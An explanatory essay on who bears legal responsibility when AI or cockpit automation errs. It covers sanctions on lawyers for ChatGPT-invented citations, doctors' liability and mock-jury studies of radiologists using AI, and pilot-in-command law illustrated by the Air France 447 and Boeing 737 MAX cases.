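Unlike a bank customer who trusts an AI agent, a lawyer or doctor who uses AI has a professional duty to check its work. Professionals personally owe a duty of care to their clients or patients, and using a tool does not transfer that duty, just as a lawyer who relies on a trainee's research is still responsible for the brief. In 2024 the US Federation of State Medical Boards advised that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The American Bar Association took a similar view of lawyers that year in Formal Opinion 512.

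### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and ChatGPT invented some. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the suit, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief that cited them. LoDuca had read the brief for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

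Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. Schwartz had already searched for one, *Varghese*, without success. But he and his colleague did not withdraw the brief. When the judge ordered them to produce the cases, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, found nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules make lawyers the gatekeepers of what they file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a document to a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. A judge who raises a violation without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing sanctions, at least in New York's federal courts. Castel based that finding on the lawyers'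 misleading statements and avoidance of the truth, and noted that the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Their client, Mata, lost his case the same day because he had sued too late.

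### Ayinde and the English rule

In London, a barrister for Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man seeking temporary housing from Haringey council, cited five cases that did not exist. At a first hearing in April 2025, the judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each (Ritchie, 2025, *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*).

Two senior judges then considered the matter together with a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank, in which 18 of 45 citations were to nonexistent cases. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. The High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) requires lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources, including research done by somebody else. The judges listed possible consequences from a public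 warning to a police investigation. For the worst cases, they mentioned the offence of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

Ayinde's barrister denied using AI to write the document. The judges concluded that she had either used it or cited false cases deliberately, and that her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings. They did not start any, partly because she was so junior, but referred her and the solicitors to their regulators. They also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures against fake citations, which puts some of the responsibility on people who never saw the document.

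### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of such decisions from around the world, *AI Hallucination Cases*. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so the total leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

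Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British collection that also includes suspected cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64 of the collection's 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers or law firms. The other 18 are mixed or unclear.

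The number of decisions in Charlotin's database fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, which puts it on pace for about 200, though that may rise as more decisions come to light. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools. The figures do not show whether lawyers have become more careful.

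### The sanctions of 2026

The harshest sanction in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* fell on the client, Affable. Failla's *Opinion and Order* describes a brief "peppered with false citations" that Affable's lawyer filed in a New York federal court in June 2025. He used AI again to write his explanation, which contained another faulty citation, and then submitted a proposed reply that cited another nonexistent case. He had run his citations through AI programs instead of reading the cases, although he could have looked them up on Westlaw and Lexis, the main legal databases.

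In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on the merits. American law generally binds clients to what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. He was already under case-ending sanctions and was apparently the lawyer who had represented Affable.

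In March 2026, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee fined two lawyers $15,000 each for briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact (Bush, 2026, *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*). It also ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and twice its costs. The court did not penalize their client because it had no evidence that the client had taken part.

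*Whiting* also adopts a strict version of the rule that a court filing should contain no citations, from AI or elsewhere, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". LawNext's *Sixth Circuit slaps steep sanctions on two lawyers for fake citations* (2026) points out that the court did not expressly find that the lawyers had used AI. The lawyers had refused to say whether they had.

Other lawyers have lost the right to practise. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that on 24 November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases and then sent a federal judge 1,395 pages of other case law. She had also neglected clients in matters unrelated to AI, so the suspension does not show how severely the court would punish an otherwise careful lawyer for four fake citations.

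Lesser penalties vary widely:

- In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay C$31,150 towards the regulator's costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).
- A federal judge removed a Californian lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000 (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes the ruling).
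- A Florida appeals court counted at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar, as Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports.
- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT had invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

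### Why nobody sues the chatbot's developer

Rule 11 allows a court to punish lawyers, law firms and the parties to a case, and the chatbot's developer is usually none of these. A sanctioned lawyer could sue the developer, but would have to overcome terms of service that warn of errors and cap damages, and explain why nobody looked up the cases. Few would sue over a $5,000 fine. A client who loses because of a fake citation has a simpler claim against the lawyer.

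That reasoning doesn't work when the person using the chatbot has no lawyer. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had helped a woman file many meritless papers in a dispute she had already settled. With no lawyer on the other side to pay its costs, the insurer had more reason to sue OpenAI.

### The medical standard of care

Courts have decided far less about doctors who rely on AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, 2024) found 51 American decisions on injuries involving software, and hardly any concerned modern AI.

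An American patient generally must prove that the doctor gave worse care than a competent doctor in the same field would have given in similar circumstances, and that this caused the injury. Courts have traditionally let the profession's own customs set that standard, which makes medicine the main exception to the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, the case of the tugs without radios. English law is similar. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment, although since *Bolitho* (1997) a court can reject an opinion that has no logical basis.

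Doctors face a dilemma when an AI system recommends something unusual, such as five times the normal dose of a cancer drug for a patient with a rare tumour. If the doctor gives the normal dose and the patient gets worse, the doctor has followed accepted practice and is probably not liable, even if the AI was right. If the doctor follows the AI and the high dose injures the patient, the doctor is probably liable. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyses these combinations and concludes that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they had already decided, which wastes much of its value.

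The standard of care can change. Once most radiologists use AI to look for brain bleeds, a radiologist who refuses to use it or dismisses its warnings without a reason may fall below that standard.

### The hospital and the device maker

A patient can often sue the hospital as well. Hospitals are liable for the negligence of doctors they employ, and American courts may also hold them liable for an independent doctor if the patient reasonably believed the doctor was on staff. Since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an Illinois case about a badly set leg, many states have also recognised that hospitals themselves owe patients a duty of care. A hospital could breach that duty by buying an AI system that nobody had tested on patients like its own, or by giving radiologists too little time to consider the system's output.

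Patients in the United States have a harder time holding the device maker liable. A maker that has properly warned the doctor usually does not also have to warn the patient. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) also bars most state-law claims over devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest form of approval, but most medical AI has gone through an easier procedure, so that bar usually does not apply.

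Under the EU's new product liability directive, the patient can sue the manufacturer without proving fault. German law also presumes that the hospital made an error if the harm came from a risk it could fully control, such as faulty equipment. It is unsettled whether a wrong AI reading counts as such a risk, because even a well-maintained system sometimes misreads a scan.

### What mock jurors decide

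Because there are so few verdicts, researchers have asked the public to judge hypothetical cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient.

When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted its advice less likely to be liable than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, participants did not treat doctors who followed the advice as clearly worse than those who rejected it. The dilemma may therefore be milder in front of a jury than in legal theory. The study predates ChatGPT, and jurors today may trust AI more or less than its participants did.

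In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Bernstein and colleagues told 652 American adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed a cancer. The participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who decided that the radiologist had not.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
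|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the finding too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse after overruling a correct AI warning, but had no statistically significant benefit when the AI had made the same mistake. Other groups were also told how often the AI was wrong, which tended to help the radiologist. A defence lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear about the AI's false alarms.

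In a 2026 follow-up study in *Nature Health*, members of the same team used another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75% of participants decided against the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

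Because these experiments assign the scenarios at random, they are good evidence that a single fact, such as an ignored warning, changes how people judge a doctor. The percentages do not predict verdicts, since participants read a short summary and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate. *Outcomes of Medical Malpractice Litigation Against US Physicians* (Jena and colleagues, 2012) found that under 5% of the claims studied ended in a trial verdict, and that doctors won about 80% of those trials. In the *NEJM AI* study, by contrast, a majority decided against the radiologist even when there was no AI. The experiments may be more useful for understanding settlements, because an insurer that fears how jurors will react to an ignored warning has a reason to offer more.

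### Is there time to check?

Lack of time is a weak reason for not checking citations, although many professionals say they have too little time to check AI output. Looking up 20 cases at three minutes each takes an hour, and Hicks describes free tools for checking citations against court records. When Affable's lawyer pleaded lack of time, the judge answered that if he "could not verify a citation, he should not have cited it". Output from specialised research products also needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products, though newer versions may do better.

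A lawyer can confirm in three minutes that a case exists, but confirming that it supports the argument sometimes takes longer. Fake cases are the easiest AI errors to catch, and Hicks warns that other errors can harm the client unnoticed.

The objection is much stronger in medicine. An emergency doctor can't leave out a patient the way a lawyer can leave out a citation, and nobody can recalculate by hand a risk score that combines hundreds of measurements. The doctor can only judge whether the result is plausible, and in the experiments on human oversight, doctors did worse at this when researchers planted errors in the AI advice. Holding a doctor fully responsible for an error that no colleague would have caught blames the nearest human without making the patient safer. The legal standard allows for this in principle, because it is based on what a competent doctor would have done in the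 same circumstances. If the hospital allows three minutes per scan, its liability should depend on whether three minutes was enough.

A common argument for holding professionals responsible for AI errors is that it makes them check, and that a lawyer who could blame ChatGPT wouldn't. This is partly right, but the incentive depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose an hour of checking costs a lawyer $300, an unchecked AI brief has a 10% chance of containing a fake case, and half of the fakes are noticed. With a $5,000 fine, skipping the check costs $250 on average, which is less than checking. With a $15,000 fine, it costs $750. In *Whiting*, the court cited the continuing stream of similar cases as a reason for choosing the larger amount. A suspension would cost a lawyer far more than either fine.

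Courts can also reward people for taking responsibility. In November 2026, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

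### Agree, refuse or verify

The mock-juror results give a radiologist a reason to act on every AI warning. Suppose the AI flags a scan, and the radiologist examines it carefully and sees only a 0.1% chance of a bleed. A follow-up scan costs €400, and a missed bleed would cause €200,000 of harm. The expected harm from skipping the follow-up is €200, so the scan is not worth its cost. But the insurer pays for it, and the radiologist could be sued for skipping it, so ordering it is safer for the radiologist.

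It would usually be a mistake for a radiologist to avoid AI altogether so that no record of an ignored warning exists. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses ten brain bleeds over several years, and all ten patients sue. If the percentages in the table were the chances of losing, the radiologist would lose about 5.6 of the cases. Now suppose AI flags seven of the ten bleeds, and the radiologist acts on six warnings and overrules one. That leaves one overruled warning and three bleeds that both AI and the radiologist missed, for an expected 2.2 losses. AI would increase expected losses only if the radiologist overruled at least six of the seven correct warnings.

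Refusing to use AI is already uncommon among people entering the legal profession. Hicks cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms used AI at work. A firm that bans AI may not find out who is using it.

Professionals have more reason to check AI output carefully when they can later prove they did. A lawyer can save a copy of each case with the relevant passage marked. A radiologist can record an opinion before seeing the AI's result and then write down a reason for any disagreement, which the 2026 experiment suggests jurors would respect. But reading each scan twice takes longer, and the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in a shift. If only the radiologist is liable for a missed bleed, the hospital saves money by leaving too little time for the second reading.

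## The pilot in command and cockpit automation

Aviation law makes the pilot in command, normally the captain, responsible for a flight and gives them final authority over it. No law puts one person in charge of everything that happens to a hospital patient. Pilots have also worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In 1914 the American aviator Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot near Paris by flying past the judges with both hands in the air.

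### The rule and its origin

The international version of the rule is in *Annex 2* (2024) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The pilot in command is responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain is still responsible when the co-pilot or the autopilot is flying. The pilot in command also has "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft" and may depart from the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary.

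In the United States, 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the flight rules as far as necessary, but must explain the deviation in writing if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks. An additional rule for airlines makes the captain responsible for the safety of everyone on board and gives the captain full authority over the crew (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

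Pilots remain responsible for avoiding a collision even when the safest action is to follow an automated instruction. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that instructs the crew to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, one crew received an instruction to climb from the system while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller and hit a cargo plane that was descending on its own system's instruction. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. ICAO later made clear that pilots should follow the system in such a conflict, but Annex 2 still makes the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action will best avoid a collision.

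Aviation took the idea of a single commander from ships. Choi (2025), in *Criminal liability of pilots in aviation accident cases*, traces states' duty to punish rule-breaking to a draft treaty from 1910. Its drafters wanted violations punished even when no accident had happened, because pilots might otherwise think they could ignore the rules as long as they were lucky. The draft never came into force, but the Paris Convention of 1919 required states to prosecute and punish people who broke its flight rules. Article 12 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, which still applies, keeps the duty to prosecute. These treaties bind states, not pilots, so a prosecutor still needs an offence in national law.

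Captains have the training and authority they need to carry out their responsibility. Pilots need a licence and, for large aircraft, a type rating, a qualification for that model. Airlines must train them and check them regularly in simulators, and a captain can refuse to take off in a faulty aircraft. The AI Act also requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence and authority, but it does not require them to hold a licence or pass a test.

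### Command, compensation and punishment

The pilot-in-command rule determines who commands the flight, but not who compensates the victims or whom a court should punish. A captain who flies correctly and crashes because of a hidden defect has broken no rule. Even when the captain is at fault, passengers on international flights normally claim against the airline.

The Montreal Convention of 1999 governs most of those claims. An airline must pay for a passenger's death or bodily injury if an accident on board, or while boarding or leaving, caused it. For losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights (SDR, a unit of the International Monetary Fund), it must pay even if it did nothing wrong. That threshold has applied since 28 December 2024. The airline must also pay any proven loss above the threshold, without a cap, unless it proves that it and its staff were not negligent or that somebody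 else's negligence was the only cause. A passenger's own carelessness, such as ignoring the seat belt sign, can reduce what the airline owes both below and above the threshold.

In October 2008, for example, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false data to the flight control computers, which twice pitched the nose down, throwing people against the ceiling and injuring at least 119. Suppose the same thing happens on an international flight today and one passenger's spinal injury causes a loss of $600,000. If an SDR is worth $1.40, the airline owes about $213,000 regardless of fault. If the airline had ignored a warning about the unit, it would probably owe the remaining $387,000 as well. If it can prove that the manufacturer's negligence was the only cause, it owes nothing more, and the passenger has to claim the $387,000 from the manufacturer.

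The convention leaves the airline free to seek recourse from the manufacturer, and passengers can sue the manufacturer directly under ordinary product liability law. They often have good reason to do so in the United States, where juries can award large sums. The convention bars punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish) against the airline but not against the manufacturer.

American courts have also held pilots and air traffic controllers at fault for the same accident. In *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines* (1967), the Second Circuit upheld findings of negligence against both the airline and the federal government over a 1962 crash in fog at New York's Idlewild airport. The crew had mishandled its attempt to abandon the landing, but the captain's final authority did not excuse the controllers, who had failed to report that visibility had dropped from a mile to three-quarters of a mile.

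Punishment depends on national law and varies much more. French prosecutors regularly bring manslaughter charges after fatal crashes, but American prosecutors rarely do. Aviation authorities can also suspend a pilot's licence without a criminal case.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. He was still the pilot in command. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what happened next in its final report (2012):

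- **2:10:05.** Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling.
- **The next 46 seconds.** The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet towards 38,000 feet and slowed down.
- **2:10:51.** The stall warning began to sound continuously. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The co-pilot mostly kept pulling it up.
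- **About 2:11:40.** The captain returned. The measured speed was now so low that the computers rejected the data, and the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the warning started again.
- **2:14:28.** The aircraft hit the Atlantic. Everyone on board died.

The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. The BEA found that the co-pilot's inputs had destabilised the aircraft and that the crew never recognised the stall. It also found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speeds. The cockpit displays did not clearly identify the speed problem, the BEA found, and some automatic guidance may have encouraged the crew to keep the nose up.

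The criminal case took almost 17 years. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but an appeal court sent Airbus and Air France to trial for involuntary manslaughter. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both. The court found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

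On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to the key points published by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). In the court's list of faults, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), Airbus had:

- classified the failure of the speed probes as "major" instead of "hazardous", a rating that could have led the authorities to order new training or ground the aircraft
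- been slow to warn airlines about earlier incidents
- not displayed a message explaining the cause of the failure
- not introduced a new stall recovery procedure before the accident

Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and made poor use of reports from crews who had had the same problem in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each failure had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. It rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash. The court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*.

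The two judgments differ mainly on whether better information and training would have changed what the pilots did. Earlier incidents had given Airbus and Air France a clear warning, but the crews in those incidents had kept control of their aircraft, so the companies could argue that this crew's response was exceptional. The appeal court has the stronger argument on negligence, because a manufacturer that learns of repeated failures shouldn't rely on every crew coping. But "certain" is a strong word for causation when the pilots did not respond correctly to a stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds.

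French law made it easier to convict the companies than their managers. A company that contributed indirectly to a death can be convicted for ordinary negligence, but an individual who did so can be convicted only for a more serious fault. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* (2026) reports that some Brazilian families were disappointed that no executives had faced charges.

The convictions are not final. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews only questions of law. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own submissions at the first trial.

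Four months later, a Paris court convicted another airline of involuntary manslaughter. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports that the Spanish company Swiftair, which owned the crashed aircraft and had chartered it to Air Algérie, also received the maximum fine of €225,000. Ice had probably blocked pressure sensors on the engines. The automatic thrust control relied on their false readings and supplied too little power, so the aircraft slowed until it stalled.

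### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down if a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor (Yamat, 2026, *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old*). Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

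The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pilots who flew the previous 737 model needed only a short computer course, not a simulator session, to fly the MAX. Boeing reasoned that MCAS would rarely activate and that a failure would resemble a "runaway stabiliser", a fault that all 737 pilots already had a procedure for. But a faulty sensor that activated MCAS also set off a stall warning and false speed and altitude alerts, so the crew had to find the cause amid several alarms.

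Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 after a wrongly calibrated sensor triggered MCAS. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing the controls to the co-pilot. The day before, another crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser.

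Boeing then told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the procedure. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX.

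Boeing has paid most of the compensation. It did not contest liability to the families of the Ethiopian Airlines crash victims, so juries only had to decide how much it owed. The first verdict, in November 2025, was for $28.45 million. In May 2026 another jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American. According to Virginia Business, this included $21 million for what she went through on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for her family's grief. Virginia Business also reports that Boeing has settled more than 90% of the civil cases. RTHK's *US$29mn awarded to family of Boeing 737 MAX victim* (2026) reports a third award in August, to the family of Mick Ryan, an engineer with the United Nations.

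The criminal case concerned what Boeing had told the FAA, not the deaths. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts the case's history. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in a deal that suspended the prosecution. In 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the deal by failing to run an adequate compliance programme, but a year later the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested $1.1 billion.

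Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because he had no authority to reject the agreement, although he said it "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The agreement let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. The families then asked all of that court's judges to review the decision, according to *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026).

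The $1.1 billion includes a $444.5 million fund for the victims' estates, which was due to begin payments in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). An equal split would give each estate about $1.3 million. The only person prosecuted over the MAX was Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the model, and a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

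### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company that made it.

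Elish developed the idea partly from Air France 447, so that accident cannot independently confirm it. The later appeal judgment also complicates the idea. For most of 17 years the pilots' mistakes were the companies' best defence, and the acquittal left that defence largely intact. The Court of Appeal then rejected it, and the French pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed the decision "with gravity and satisfaction" in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

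The 737 MAX is a fairer test because Elish first presented the idea before the crashes. Early reactions to the crashes fit the idea. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures in some cases, and an American congressman suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. But most of the legal responsibility fell on Boeing. Two aircraft with the same software had crashed within five months, and the Lion Air crew could not have known that MCAS existed.

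Blame seems to stay with the human operator longer when others have coped with the same failure, as other crews had before Air France 447. Their recoveries are a poor test of whether the system is safe. If 99 crews in 100 can recover from a sensor failure, the crew that doesn't has probably performed worse than average, but a manufacturer that expects 1,000 such failures should expect ten crashes.

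The pilots' mistakes still mattered. American and French investigators both criticised Ethiopia's final report on flight 302 for saying too little about the crew's performance, including their leaving the engines at take-off power. A company can be mainly at fault even when the pilots also made mistakes, and ignoring those mistakes in an investigation would make it harder to train other pilots to avoid them.

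The pilots died in all three accidents, so courts could not punish them, but a pilot who survives can be prosecuted. In 1997 a Japan Airlines MD-11 pitched up and down violently during its descent, fatally injuring a flight attendant. Japanese prosecutors accused the captain of causing this by pulling on the controls while the autopilot was engaged, but a court acquitted him in 2004.

### AI in the cockpit

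Pilots' associations want pilots to control the decisions they are responsible for. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations propose that an AI system should only give pilots options, with an explanation and a level of confidence for each. Pilots would choose the option, start any action and always be able to override the system. The associations consider AI unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can trace how it reached its output.

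They also warn that sharing decisions with AI would make liability unclear and could lead people to choose what protects them from blame over what is safest. The mock-jury studies of radiologists support this concern, since their findings gave doctors a reason to act on every warning. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* adds that fear of legal consequences may discourage pilots from acting decisively in an emergency. It cites the 737 MAX as an example of automation that sidelined pilots' judgment.

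These groups have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but the argument about control doesn't depend on that. Their rule that AI should only present options is harder to defend. The collision avoidance system gives one instruction because the crew has only seconds to react, and Überlingen showed the danger of making pilots choose between conflicting advice. A rule that allows a single recommendation in urgent cases, which the pilot can override, would fit existing practice better.

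Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, criticises current automation from a designer's point of view. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), she said that a human can delegate authority to an automated system and take it back, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". The system may then act on its own, while the pilot has to notice subtle problems and take over at once. Pritchett pointed out that a 1951 report had already found that people are poor monitors.

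This describes the rule on command accurately, although 14 CFR 91.3 makes pilots responsible for operating the aircraft, which is narrower than guaranteeing a safe outcome. It does not describe who pays compensation, because Boeing paid far more than any pilot could have. Pritchett's point about design is stronger. Automation that detected its limits and alerted the pilots early would give them more time than an autopilot that just disconnects. Pritchett also suggested automating dull work, such as routine radio calls, and leaving pilots more of the flying to maintain their skills.

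Accident statistics can also make pilots look worse than they are. According to Pritchett, about 20% of normal commercial flights have a technical malfunction, and pilots usually deal with it. A count of accidents caused by "pilot error" leaves out those successes, so it is weak evidence of how safe the same flights would be without pilots.

### Incentives and the conditions for a workable rule

Pilots on board risk their own lives in a crash, so the threat of punishment adds little to their incentive to avoid one. It may do more to deter lapses such as drinking before a flight or skipping a checklist, which a pilot can come to think are harmless. For automation, the incentives of companies matter more, because companies decide how it works and how much training pilots receive.

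Criminal fines of €225,000 barely affect those decisions. Suppose an airline could give 600 pilots a simulator session on unreliable speed readings for €1,000 each. The €600,000 total would exceed the maximum fine, so the fine alone would not justify the training even if a crash and a conviction were certain. But at €1 million for each of 228 deaths, compensation would come to €228 million, and the training would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a crash by about 0.3 percentage points. An insured airline bears this cost mainly through its premiums, however, so its incentive to train also depends on whether the insurer checks the training.

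Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid simulator training. According to a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training, or $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft. The grounding cost Boeing many times more, but large losses deter a company only if its decision-makers think the losses are likely.

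Holding pilots responsible for automated flight is reasonable only if they can prevent the harm. The two accidents differed in how far the pilots had what they needed to prevent it.

| Condition | Air France 447 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Power to override | The pilots had manual control throughout | The pilots could disable MCAS, but the Ethiopian crew then couldn't move the stabiliser by hand |
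| Training | The co-pilots had not practised manual flying at high altitude with unreliable speeds | The Lion Air crew had no information about MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew had only written guidance |
| Time to react | The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, but one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten |
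| Independent investigation | The BEA examined the companies' roles as well as the crew's | Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators both identified MCAS as a cause |

Air France 447 shows that the power to override is of little use to a crew that does not understand what is happening. More training would have helped on both aircraft, but it is a weak remedy for a system that requires pilots to respond correctly within seconds. Redesigning MCAS was the better remedy. Boeing's revised version compares readings from two sensors, activates only once for each event and can't overpower the pilot.

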